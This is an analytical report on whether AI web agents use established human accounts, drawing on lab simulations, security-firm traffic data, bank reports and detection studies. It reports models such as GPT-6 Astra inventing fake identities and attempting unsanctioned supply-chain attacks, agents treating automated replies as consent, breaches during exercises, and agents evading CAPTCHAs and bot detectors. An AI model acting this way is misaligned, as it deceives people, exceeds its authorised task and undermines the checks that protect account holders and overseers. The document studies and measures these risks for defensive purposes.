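I think this is mostly because DseWiki is open to community edits, as Wikipedia is, so an account with a respectable history would have gained the agents very little. On GitHub, the agent needed a stranger to approve its work, and it invented people who might persuade that stranger. If this explanation is right, the kind of account an agent uses depends on the obstacles to its goal, and we should look for aged accounts on sites where a new account can't do what the agent needs.

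### How often GPT-6 Astra attacked in simulation

After the July incident, AISI moved this kind of test into full simulation. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests from before the model's release in which language models simulated every website and tool, so nothing the agent did could reach a real person. AISI again switched off the cyber filters. Astra's unsanctioned attack activities included creating fake identities, and it engaged in such activities more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5.

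It is harder to say how often this happened, because sources give three different rates. Gooding reports 60 of 499 runs (12%), citing OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a rate more than twice as high. Järviniemi and colleagues reported 32% in November.

| Source | Condition or measure | Runs | Rate |
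|---|---|---|---|
| Gooding | Instructions did not address internet access | 499 | 12% |
| Gooding | Instructions prohibited internet access | 500 | 0.4% |
| Constantin | Ran supply-chain attacks | 500 (inferred) | 29.2% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Tried to deliver malicious code | 300 | 32% |

The November study ran Astra through 100 scenarios three times each, for 300 runs. The 29.2% figure cannot come from those runs, because 87 out of 300 is 29.0% and 88 is 29.3%. But 146 out of 500 is exactly 29.2%, and 500 runs would be 100 scenarios run five times each, as the researchers did for most other models. So the two higher figures probably come from separate batches of much the same test, and they agree fairly well. The 12% figure is too far below them to be chance, so either the scenarios changed or the testers were counting a different stage of the attack.

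The two figures from the system card may be the most useful, since the conditions behind them appear to differ in only one instruction. Prohibiting internet access cut the rate by a factor of thirty. That is encouraging for anyone who writes instructions for agents, but a web agent needs the internet to do its work, and we can infer little from this result about the effect of a ban on inventing people.

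None of these rates measures fake identities directly, but the November study treats creating one as a separate stage, between investigating an outsider and delivering malicious code, and gives the numbers for one model. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs (27%) but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. The gap may be unusually wide, because the model reasoned at such length that most of its runs hit a limit before the end. Even so, an agent can create a fake identity without getting as far as an attack, and anyone who counts only attacks will miss those accounts.

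In the same study, the rate of attempted delivery was 60% for Mythos 5 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The study's ranking of Astra and Sol appears to conflict with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which presents Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Gooding reports that in OpenAI's own test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. These results can both be right, because AISI started its agents on hard challenges after a series of failed attempts. That is a good way to find out what a model does when it is stuck, but it gives a poor estimate of how the model behaves on average.

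A deeper problem with the Astra figures is that in 89% of the November runs, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Using a fake identity that deceives nobody is closer to writing fiction than to committing fraud. Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks were still outside Astra's assigned task, and that other models have wrongly declared real people to be simulated. I accept both points, but the 32% figure still isn't an estimate of what Astra would do on the real GitHub. It is better evidence that Astra treats false identities as one of the tools available to it.

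The low rates for some newer models are also hard to interpret. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, but it and Anthropic's other recent models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were being tested for alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). They may have better values, or they may just be better at recognizing tests.

Gooding reports that Astra tried to ask permission 81% of the time in a set of runs that AISI picked as likely to cause trouble. In 27%, it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. An agent with delegated access that accepts an automatic reply as the owner's agreement could use the person's account without consent and still have a record of asking for permission.

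### No case of an agent acquiring an aged account

No AI agent is publicly known to have decided on its own to buy an aged human account or to take one over for its history. The GitHub accounts were new, and passing them from agent to agent was a new practice. Exposed credentials gave agents access, but there is no sign that the agents also sought a good reputation.

The simulations provide the nearest thing to an exception. Gooding reports that Astra sometimes aged a fabricated account by making legitimate contributions to a project, building trust before it tried to get malicious code accepted. Trust can build quickly. In the trust formula from the start, three good acts and no bad ones raise belief in an account from 0 to 0.6. Maintainers don't calculate trust that way, but they do welcome a stranger's fourth bug fix more readily after three useful ones. An agent can do useful work cheaply,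 so on a site where work earns trust, it may prefer building a reputation to buying one.

An agent would have more reason to acquire someone else's account when it can't open its own. When Mythos 5 failed to complete an attack in the November simulations, its stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. In one run, Mythos 5 couldn't get an email address or a GitHub account. It described the account route as "captcha-dead" and gave up on the plan unless a release happened to appear. A working account in someone else's name would have removed that obstacle. The model doesn't raise this idea in the published excerpt, and the CAPTCHA was part of the simulation. But I expect the first real case to start like this, with a task that requires an account, a sign-up page the agent can't get through, and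 a leaked password or means of payment it can use.

The absence of a case is weaker evidence than it would be if someone had been looking for one. The November study's stages include creating a fake identity but not acquiring a real one, so its published rates would not have revealed such a case.

The broadest search concerns break-ins rather than the use of compromised accounts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked as if they might involve internet access, and found nothing else of similar or worse severity. This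 is reassuring about break-ins, but an agent that quietly used a stranger's old account to post a comment might not have counted as severe enough. The search also covered only the company's own testing and training, not its customers' use.

Public knowledge also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Nolan notes that no American law required OpenAI to report the wiki incident. In July, OpenAI's agents breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The invited outside investigators could examine only about a week of activity, and their remit did not cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

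A successful case outside a laboratory would be even harder to find. The website's staff would see an old account behaving a little differently, and only the agent's operator would have the transcript. This is a reason to keep looking, but the lack of visible traces is not evidence that such cases exist.

A person can also direct an agent to use a stolen account. Suppose the kettle maker buys a shopper's account and tells an agent to post reviews from it. He chooses the account and its purpose, and the agent writes the reviews. The model doesn't have to misbehave beyond following a bad instruction, and established accounts are on sale at prices a business can afford, so this seems much more likely than an agent deciding to buy an account itself. The incidents above can't show how common it is, because in none of them did a person ask the agent to pose as someone else.

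The two cases also call for different remedies. If a person chose the account, investigators can follow the payment and prosecute him, whatever software he used. If the agent chose it, the operator may not know, and prevention depends on the model's training, its instructions and whoever monitors it. A website can't easily tell which case it is facing, and neither can a bank that finds an agent in a customer's account.

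## What traffic data from websites and banks show

Security firms watch billions of requests to the websites they protect, so they can notice patterns that no single test would produce. But unlike the investigators of the GitHub and wiki incidents, they don't have the agents' transcripts, and they rarely know who instructed the agents.

### How security firms sort visitors

Besides a visitor's network address, fingerprint and behaviour, a security firm can read the name that the visitor's software sends. The name is the easiest of these signals to read but the least reliable, because any program can send any name. Several AI companies publish the network addresses of their crawlers, so a site can check whether a visitor using a crawler's name comes from one of them. The security company GreyNoise checked visitors that used the names of AI crawlers while searching for files of passwords and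 keys. According to PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses*, none of the addresses that sent forged names appeared on the companies' lists. This check does not help with an agent that runs in its user's own browser, because the agent has the user's address.

Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, relies on behaviour instead. It divides automated visitors into good agents that disclose who they are, good agents that don't, and malicious ones. A "good" agent is therefore one that Arkose didn't see doing anything bad. If the kettle maker's agent signs in to a bought account with the right password and posts one polite review, Arkose could easily classify it as good.

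These firms sell protection against the automated traffic they measure, which gives them a reason to overstate it. Their customers also pay to have such traffic filtered, perhaps because they attract more of it than other sites. Other errors make the figures too low. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, points out that about 60% of the customers of DataDome, a bot-protection company, use another service that removes the simplest bots first, so DataDome never sees them.

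In National Mortgage News' *Bad bots are taking over the web. Banks are their top target*, a former bank security chief called an earlier edition of the annual bot report by Thales, another security company, "directionally correct but not surgically precise". That description fits the field as a whole, though it may be too generous. DataDome classed about 26.5% of requests as automated in the year to June 2026, whereas Cloudflare put bots at 57.4% of web page traffic for one week in June. Figures for AI traffic differ even more. AI made up 1.25% of DataDome's traffic, while Akamai (2026), which delivers and protects websites, reported that AI bots made up 47.9% of traffic to its commerce customers in December 2025. Different customers are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly fortyfold, so the two companies are probably counting different things.

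### Fast growth from a small base

DataDome has published the most detailed growth figures. The table combines those in Rijo's article, a DataDome press release, and two articles by Abu-Fadel (2026): *DataDome says bad bot traffic jumped 124%* and *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*.

| What DataDome counted | Period | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| All AI traffic | July 2025 to June 2026 | 52.7 billion |
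| AI agent requests | January to March 2026 | 12.2 billion |
| | April to June 2026 | 17.7 billion |
| | July to September 2026 | nearly 25 billion |
| AI agent requests to login pages | January 2026 | 11.9 million |
| | June 2026 | 99.7 million |
| Requests from agentic browsers | August 2026 | 12.5 million |
| | September 2026 | 58.2 million |

DataDome's count of AI agents includes crawlers that collect pages for AI companies, and much of the second-quarter traffic came from crawlers linked to Meta. The web agents in question are closer to what DataDome calls agentic browsers, which are browsers operated by an AI system. Traffic from agentic browsers more than quadrupled in a month. But if 52.7 billion requests were 1.25% of a year's traffic, the network handles about 350 billion requests in an average month, and agentic browsers made roughly one in 6,000 of them in September.

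Most of that traffic came from two products. ChatGPT's cloud browser made 27.4 million requests, and Muse, Meta's new personal agent, made 19.5 million in its first nine days. So a large part of the increase probably came from ordinary customers trying something new.

Visits to login pages, where an account thief would start, rose eightfold. The 99.7 million visits in June were about eight times the entire agentic browser traffic in August, so unless that traffic collapsed over the summer, most of them must have come from other AI software, such as crawlers following a link. The count also doesn't show how many of these visitors entered a password.

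Conventional bots still test far more passwords than AI agents do. Credential stuffing made up 6.7% of DataDome's "bad bot" traffic over the year, which works out to about 1% of all requests, or some 3.6 billion in an average month. That is about sixty times the September traffic from agentic browsers, and nearly all of that browser traffic may have been harmless.

Thales (2026) reports a steeper rise, from 2 million to 25 million blocked AI-driven requests a day during 2025. That count can grow because more requests arrive, because Thales gets better at recognising them or because its customers choose to block more. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Driven Bot Attacks Surge 12.5x, Dominate Internet Traffic in 2025* describes the rise as a surge in "attacks" that causes widespread account takeovers, but the count of blocked requests doesn't support that claim. Thales also counts takeovers.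 Financial services suffered 46% of them, according to BriefGlance's *AI-Driven Bot Attacks Surge 12.5x, Blurring Security Lines*, a weak secondary source that doesn't report how many involved an AI agent.

### A password attack under an agent's name

In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from software that used the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Pogorelec (2026) reports the case in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, using data collected by the security firm Cequence. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The traffic was credential stuffing and did not come from the real agent.

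The attackers presumably hoped the marketplace would let in a well-known agent, as many sites do. When DataDome (2026) sent visits with a false ChatGPT-style name to about 700,000 sites, 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged them. But the attackers don't seem to have got into any accounts at the marketplace. If one attempt in a thousand had succeeded, they would have got into about 414. They got only errors, so the site may have been rejecting the requests before it checked the passwords.

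This is almost the reverse of the concern about human accounts, because a crude bot was using the name and reputation of an AI agent. It matters mainly because such visits distort counts of agent traffic. The false visits came to about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week, so about 60% of the combined total would have been fake. Anyone who trusted the names would also have concluded that agents were attacking the marketplace.

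Such a high share is unusual. DataDome checked requests that used the names of major AI services and found that PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, nearly 2.4%, according to IT Brief New Zealand. But impostors are not spread evenly and may well concentrate on login pages, where a false name could be most useful. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes a single attacker who posed as 32 AI bots to look for credentials.

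Fingerprint, which sells device identification, surveyed 300 leaders at American financial firms, and 79% said they had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers. Abu-Fadel reports that 95% were confident they could tell real assistants from fake ones. Some of that confidence is probably misplaced, since only 45% said they had caught and stopped the fakes in real time.

### A real agent that looked like a browser

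Cequence's other autumn case involved a real agent and real customer accounts. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, new automated traffic began reaching the websites of a major telecom carrier. It grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The agent signed in to customers' accounts, looked at their bills, checked whether they could trade in old phones and put new ones in shopping carts. It also completed multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Its software identified itself as an ordinary desktop browser throughout.

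A routine browser update set the suspicious traffic apart from that of the carrier's human customers. People install a new version at different times, depending on when they switch on their computers or restart their browsers, and the human customers took about two weeks to move to it. In the suspicious traffic, the share using the new version rose from almost zero to about 98% in roughly 48 hours. Thousands of separate households are unlikely to update that quickly, but a company that runs all the browsers on its own machines can update them together.

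This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's own description of itself. But the pattern appears only across a large group of visits, so the carrier couldn't have used it to judge a single login. It would also miss an agent working inside a customer's own browser, because that browser updates on the customer's schedule. And while the pattern shows that one company ran the browsers, it doesn't establish that every account holder had agreed to the visit.

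The successful second check is better evidence of consent, though not proof, because phishing victims sometimes hand over their codes too. The simplest explanation is that the customers supplied the codes or approved the logins themselves, but Pogorelec doesn't report how the agent got through. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

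Pogorelec doesn't name the agent, but Muse fits the description. It launched in September and, according to *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026), looks like a Chrome browser on the network. If the agent was Muse, the carrier could also have used the origin of its requests as a clue. DataDome found that 99.3% of a sample of Muse requests came from data centres and similar infrastructure rather than consumer internet connections.

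The carrier's experience seems to be typical. Arkose reported that in the third quarter of 2026, 65.2% of its customers had seen agents on protected pages such as logins and checkouts, and 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity. A site that admitted only agents with a verified identity would therefore turn away nearly all the agent traffic that Arkose considers legitimate. DataDome reported a lower figure, with 80% of agents not identifying themselves properly, but it apparently counts agents rather than sessions, so a few popular agents could account for the difference.

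An agent that doesn't identify itself isn't necessarily hiding, since many sites have no way to check an agent's identity. Request signing would let them check, but it identifies the agent's operator, not the person whose account the agent is using. Suspicious behavior also proves little. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions by another agent, Instinct, as medium or high risk because Instinct used techniques common among attackers, but it linked no Instinct or Muse session to an attack.

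That zero is reassuring about the two products, but someone could still have used them in a stolen account. If a thief had a shopper's password and asked Muse to sign in and read her order history, the session would behave just like one she might have started. Arkose would find out about the theft only if she noticed and complained to the shop, and the shop passed her complaint on. The rest of Arkose's results have the same weakness. It classed 77.4% of all AI agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots, but the remaining 22.6% is not an estimate of account takeover, because it could include fake registrations, scraping or visits that Arkose couldn't classify.

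### Blocked logins that customers had asked for

Pogorelec also reports that behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a global consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of them scored too low for conventional bot detection to catch. On Cequence's scale, unlike Cloudflare's, a high score means a likely bot. Only 18%, or about 630,000, looked clearly automated, so at first sight this is the best evidence that agents using people's accounts can get past the defences.

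The figure comes from a case that Cequence had already described in the spring. *When AI Agents Become Bots* (Harrell, 2026) traces the traffic to a free software library that let AI assistants, home automation systems and other programs log in "on behalf of legitimate users" and fetch their data. *What the Rest of the Industry Isn’t Telling You* (Siefker, 2026), an earlier account by a Cequence sales executive, refers to "real end users" and valid credentials. The attempts were unauthorised because the brand hadn't permitted them, although the customers had, as far as these two sources show.

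The 82% mostly describes delegated access, which doesn't require stealing an account, but Cequence counted it as an attack. The brand still had reasons to object, because it had to pay for computers to handle millions of automated logins and the accounts contained health and fitness data. Siefker's claim that the defence disrupted no legitimate customers is hard to accept, since those customers' own assistants stopped working.

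It is also unclear how many of the programs were web agents. A home automation system that fetches the same data every hour is a script, whatever library it uses. Siefker calls all 3.51 million blocked attempts "AI-agent requests". Weeks later, Glazier (2026), who directs threat research at the same company, mentioned fewer than 100 agentic requests in its traffic and wrote that such threats were "not yet the primary vector". The two may have been looking at different traffic, but it is very unlikely that they meant the same thing by "agent".

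The 82% is also limited to attempts that Cequence blocked. To judge the conventional score fairly, one would also need to know how many human customers got equally low scores and how many automated logins neither method caught. The figure does show that a bot score can fail to flag automated visits, as also happened with the carrier's traffic.

### Agents inside bank accounts

On October 22, 2026, Axios reported that major American banks were finding unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk, and writes that some of them know of unauthorised access. Mills relies mostly on unnamed people familiar with the matter and gives no figures for agents, accounts or losses.

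"Unauthorised" has the same double meaning as in the Cequence case. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that the explanation "in a lot of cases" would be that customers had given the agent their username and password. Most banks forbid this. Most of the access Mills describes was delegated by customers without the bank's approval, though the headline could suggest a wave of break-ins.

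Some banks also tracked agents that telephoned call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. These reports are fewer and harder to explain. Such an agent may have gone beyond its task, but the bank can't be sure because it doesn't know what the task was. A customer who types "sort out this charge" may be surprised when her agent rings the bank, even though a loose reading of her request would allow the call.

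Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This may be consistent with Mills's account if the bank doesn't consider an agent sent by a customer to be rogue. Her sources say the bank has nevertheless begun to block outside agents. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are also restricting them. Most banks allow or plan to allow read-only access, which lets an agent see a balance but not move money.

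One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell whether a user authorised an agent or the agent has "gone rogue" and gained access by itself. Mills's sources said many banks have this difficulty. This is the most useful finding in the article because it comes from people who can see logins, accounts and transactions together, and banks usually know more about their users than shops or social networks do.

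Who pays for a loss can depend on whether someone took over the customer's account or the customer delegated a purchase to an agent. American law limits what consumers owe when somebody makes an electronic payment without their authority. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, warns that this protection may not apply when a customer has given an agent her payment details. Banks would gain from that reading, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, a $2,000 loss could fall on the bank after a takeover but on the customer after delegation, and a bank that can't tell the two apart can't reliably apply the rule.

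### Why delegation and takeover look alike

Suppose a shopper asks a cloud-based agent to sign in to her bank and check whether a kettle refund has arrived. A thief who has her password gives the same instruction to the same product. Both sessions come from the same company's data centre and use the same browser version and the correct password. They differ in who typed the instruction, which the bank never sees.

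Multi-factor authentication helps when the thief has only the password. After login, the thief's session may differ from the owner's, for instance if the thief adds a new payee. Cequence recommends saving extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls the account. This makes sense for a bank, where the worst harm involves moving money, but it would do little to stop a fake review.

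Even if the agent detectors that researchers test in laboratories made no mistakes, they would flag both the shopper's session and the thief's, because they can't tell whether the account holder consented. A few other records could show that.

A bank could ask the account holder whether she sent the agent, through a channel that the agent can't use. Waiting for complaints is cheaper but misses people who never notice the agent's activity. Some customers might also deny having sent an agent after it made an expensive mistake.

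The agent's provider knows which customer started the session and usually how that person pays. If that customer's name differed from the bank customer's, the bank would have reason to look closer. But this check would raise false alarms about spouses and carers, might miss a thief using a stolen AI subscription, and would require the two companies to share personal data that they may have no right to share.

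Banks could also give agents their own form of access. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* mentions accounts at the brokerage Robinhood that keep an agent's funds separate, limit what it can do and include a kill switch. If most customers used such accounts, an agent that logged in with an ordinary password would be much more suspicious than it is today, when it is probably just a customer's assistant.

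None of these firms or banks has published a count of agent sessions in compromised accounts. The available figures cover agents, login attempts or takeovers separately. Multiplying them would not give that count, because agents may be more or less common in compromised accounts than elsewhere. Thieves may prefer cheap scripts, or they may find agents especially useful for exploring unfamiliar accounts.

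A modest survey could produce a first estimate. A bank could choose 3,000 agent sessions at random and ask each account holder whether she had authorised the visit. If 0.1% of sessions were really in compromised accounts, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

If everybody replied truthfully and nobody objected, the bank could be about 95% confident that the true share was below one in a thousand. The result would apply only to the agents the bank had recognised, and only to banks, whose customers check their accounts far more carefully than most people check an old shopping or forum account.

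## What experiments show about telling agents from humans

Researchers who send their own agents to a website know which visits came from agents, so they can count a detector's mistakes, which security firms watching live traffic usually can't do. Several teams ran such experiments in 2026, and their best detectors separated agents from people almost perfectly. However, the teams tested few people and no established accounts, and a detector that makes no mistakes on a hundred human visits can still raise thousands of false alarms on a busy site.

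### What a detector can measure

A site can look for signs of an agent in the network connection, the web request, the browser and the visitor's behaviour. The kettle maker's agent met the network and browser checks when it first connected to the shop. The web request carries headers, which are short lines giving details such as the browser's name and the preferred language. Behaviour covers pointer movement, clicks, typing, scrolling and the time between actions.

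Behaviour takes the longest to collect because the visitor has to do something first. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) found that a detector using behaviour alone kept improving for about three minutes. Their agents typically finished a task sooner than that, so the kettle maker's agent might have posted its review before the detector reached its best accuracy. A detector that also used browser traits needed only about a minute.

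The timing of an agent's actions should also differ from a person's. The gaps between its actions should fall into two groups, with short gaps inside a burst and longer ones while the model is working. People read, think and act at the same time. Someone writing a kettle review, for example, might move the pointer while reading, stop halfway through a sentence and scroll back to check the product's name.

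### What became of the CAPTCHA

Before sites took these measurements, they mostly asked visitors to prove they were human. According to *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026), these tests were meant to make automation too expensive rather than impossible. Designers started with distorted text and moved on to pictures, puzzles and small games as software improved. Some attackers paid people to solve the tests.

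In July 2025, newspapers reported that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent had clicked through Cloudflare's "I am not a robot" check. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns*, the reports rested on Reddit screenshots that nobody had independently verified, and one attempt to reproduce the result failed. About six months later, Fayolle and colleagues sent the agent to a site protected by Turnstile, Cloudflare's alternative to a CAPTCHA, where it got stuck.

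*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. On uncluttered pages, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% and the weakest solved 9.4%. Four of the eight transcribed distorted text without error, so the original form of the test no longer keeps those models out. On harder versions of five of the puzzles, Opus 4.6 solved 62%, down from nearly 98% on the ordinary versions of the same five.

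Song and colleagues also checked whether the recorded clicks and drags matched how they expected a visitor to solve the puzzle. With this check, Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 45%. The models often reached the right answer in a way that failed the check. But the researchers designed the checks themselves, and their main results include no human score, so many people might fail them too.

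In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026), people solved 98.8% of a new set of puzzles at the first attempt, and the puzzles were effective against every agent tested. At that rate, a site that gave one puzzle to each of a million people would reject about 12,000 first attempts.

These tests used models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones, but newer models can get stuck too. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a transcript that Anthropic published in September, in which one of its most powerful Claude models had to pick out the shape that didn't match the others. The model kept rechecking the images and doubting its conclusions until the challenge expired. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) covered the same report. One transcript can't show how often this happens.

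A solved CAPTCHA is now weak evidence that a visitor is human, but the tests still delay or stop some agents. An established account is therefore of some use to an agent, because somebody has already passed its sign-up test.

### Agents that got through and still left traces

Fayolle and colleagues compared how well agents got past website defences with how recognisable the agents were. The team built nine protected websites and one without protection. The defences included written instructions asking bots to stay away, filters that reject visitors by name, CAPTCHAs, a calculation that the visitor's computer had to perform, and Cloudflare's free products. Two sites combined several of these. In January and February 2026, the researchers sent six web agents to the sites, along with simpler scrapers and automation tools. An agent succeeded if it filled in and submitted a short form. After the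 team discarded failed or incomplete records, 1,383 visits remained, including the researchers' own.

Two of the six agents, the open-source OpenClaw and Anthropic's browser extension Claude for Chrome, got past every defence. Claude for Chrome did so with one model, but with another it found the right part of a CAPTCHA and then failed to click it. So a defence can appear to work only because an agent failed at a small step.

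The tests may also have understated the defences. The researchers ran their local tests from university IP addresses with a good reputation, and one Cloudflare product let through even simple scrapers that identified themselves by name. They did not test Cloudflare's paid products, which give site owners more control.

Even when the agents got through, they didn't look human. The team trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to identify whether a person had made each visit or, if not, which tool had. It used only technical traits, not how the visitor moved or typed.

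| Information the classifier used | Visits it labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Opening message of the encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Network address and provider | 59.6% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser traits and request headers | 93.1% |
| All of them | 99.3% |

The classifier probably recognised agents that the defences let in partly because it had an easier task. It had been trained on examples of every tool in the test, whereas a commercial product has to classify unfamiliar visitors. The product's customers also lose money when it blocks a genuine shopper, so they may prefer to let doubtful visitors through.

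All the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, using Chrome and Firefox. Running several agents on the same computers helped, because the classifier couldn't recognise those agents by their hardware. But the public uses a much wider range of devices, such as phones, old tablets and work laptops with unusual settings. A shop therefore can't use the 99.3% figure to estimate how many of its human customers the classifier would mistake for agents.

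Some agents offer a stealth mode meant to make them harder to detect, but it often made them easier to detect. The ordinary cloud version of one agent passed two checks that its stealth version failed. Fayolle and colleagues explain that disguises can produce combinations of traits that real browsers rarely show. This agent's stealth version also connected from addresses with a poor reputation, so the disguise may not be the only reason it failed. Product developers could fix either problem, so the finding may not last.

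### What behaviour adds

Choudhary and colleagues designed several measurements to capture the rhythm of pauses and bursts, but found them unnecessary. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser on ten tasks, such as filling in forms, searching and logging in. They compared these with a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions of people solving CAPTCHAs and with 5,000 simulated bots.

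Researchers trained four standard classifiers to distinguish humans from bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions by AI agents. A simple neural network classified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human, compared with 34.5% for SAINT, a more elaborate network, and 30.0% for random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, classified none as human.

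Choudhary and colleagues call XGBoost's success brittle because it depended on the agents' sessions lacking certain mouse and scrolling signals, which they regard as a coincidence. To fix this, they added a third category, "agent", to the classifiers and trained them on examples. The new detectors caught every agent in all 30 runs, as well as all 1,274 additional sessions in which the researchers had disguised the agent's movements, including some that replayed recordings of real people.

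The three-category detectors seem more like XGBoost than the word "brittle" suggests, because they also rely largely on missing input signals. When the researchers removed measurements one at a time, they could drop the four that described the agent's rhythm without any loss of detection. The detectors were recognising the software that operated the browser. All the sessions used one model and one type of control software, and the researchers expect agents that control a browser in other ways would probably require different detectors.

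The people in this study also did different tasks from the agents. They solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse and never typed or scrolled, while the agents filled in forms and read long pages, so the detectors might have been recognizing the task instead of the agent. When the researchers removed every measurement connected with the task, the detectors still detected all the agents. This is good evidence against that explanation, but other differences remain between the two sets of recordings, which came from separate sources.

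In the main runs, the detectors never labeled a person as an agent, but they labeled some people as bots. SAINT mislabeled about 1.5% of human sessions this way. The rate on a real site could be higher or lower, because the researchers invented the bots and deliberately made some resemble people.

Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 undergraduates book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a website built for the study. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and the students made 546 in total. The researchers scored their classifiers with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. With browser traits alone, the score was 0.82, partly because three of the agents had the same traits when they ran on the same Mac. With typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour, it was above 0.999, and with everything together it was 1.

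The scores fell when a classifier was tested on a task it had not been trained on. With behaviour alone, F1 dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding browser traits brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. Those higher scores may be slightly inflated, because the students used their own computers while the agents ran on a few laboratory machines or in their makers' data centres. A classifier could do well partly by learning to recognise the laboratory's equipment.

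Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot and probably recognised it because it identified itself. The researchers' own detector caught all seven, but they had trained it on those same agents, and it would not recognise a new product by name.

### Which model is at work?

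Once a site's operator knows that a visitor is an agent, they may want to know which model controls it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same browser software and up to 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. A script recorded what each agent did on the page and when.

The study's headline figure is an F1 of up to 96%, but that is the score for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks. The average over all four sets was about 75%, and one model scored only 45% on a set of shopping tasks. Guessing among 14 models would give about 7%, so even the weakest result was well above chance. The classifier's average score rose from 27% after ten recorded events to 72% after a hundred, so a short visit may reveal little.

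The most useful measurements in this study were how long an agent paused and how much its pauses varied. This is consistent with Choudhary and colleagues' findings, because the two studies made different comparisons. All 14 models here used the same software, so they could be told apart by their speed but not by their software.

When Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the software around the models, a classifier trained on the old software did little better than chance. Training on both kinds of software brought the score back to between 74% and 81%. The classifier could often tell that a session came from a model it had never seen, but far from reliably. The model it recognised best after training was among the hardest to flag as unfamiliar when the researchers left it out of the training data. A site that relied on this method would have to keep collecting new examples. *Whose Agent Are You?*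 (2026) takes a related approach, combining network traffic with interaction patterns to identify agents.

A shop couldn't tell from the model's name whether the account's owner had sent the agent, but the name could help investigators decide which AI company to ask for records.

### Nobody tested an established account

None of these studies put an agent inside an established, logged-in account. Fayolle and colleagues built websites that tracked visitors with a cookie and had no accounts. Choudhary and colleagues included a login task, but on a public practice page. Lugoloobi and colleagues visited the real Amazon and started every session with a fresh browser.

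The nearest case comes from research on recommendations. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), agents ran new accounts, created for the study, on X for about three weeks around the American election of November 2024. The researchers had to allow for temporary locks on the accounts, but they were studying what X showed its users and did not measure how well the platform detected agents.

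An established account could help or hinder detection. The platform might treat it more leniently, as Twitter did with older accounts in 2013, or might notice the agent sooner because it has a record of how the owner normally uses the site. The laboratory experiments don't show which is more likely, because their detectors classified each visit without any record of the account. They also measure only what can be detected, while a platform's staff decide how much suspicion justifies a block.

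Researchers could test this without stealing or buying accounts. Volunteers could let an agent use their old accounts while the same agent attempted the same tasks from new ones. If the site stopped 40% of visits from new accounts and 20% from old ones, about 80 visits of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference. The team would need the platform's permission, as Thomas and colleagues had from Twitter in 2013. The test would show how much an account's history helps, but it would not fully reproduce a theft, because a thief often logs in from a different device and location.

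### How often would an alert be right?

Suppose a platform had a detector for the problem itself, sessions in compromised accounts. It catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of all other sessions. That sounds accurate, but the share of alerts that are right also depends on how common compromised accounts are. If p is the proportion of sessions in compromised accounts, then

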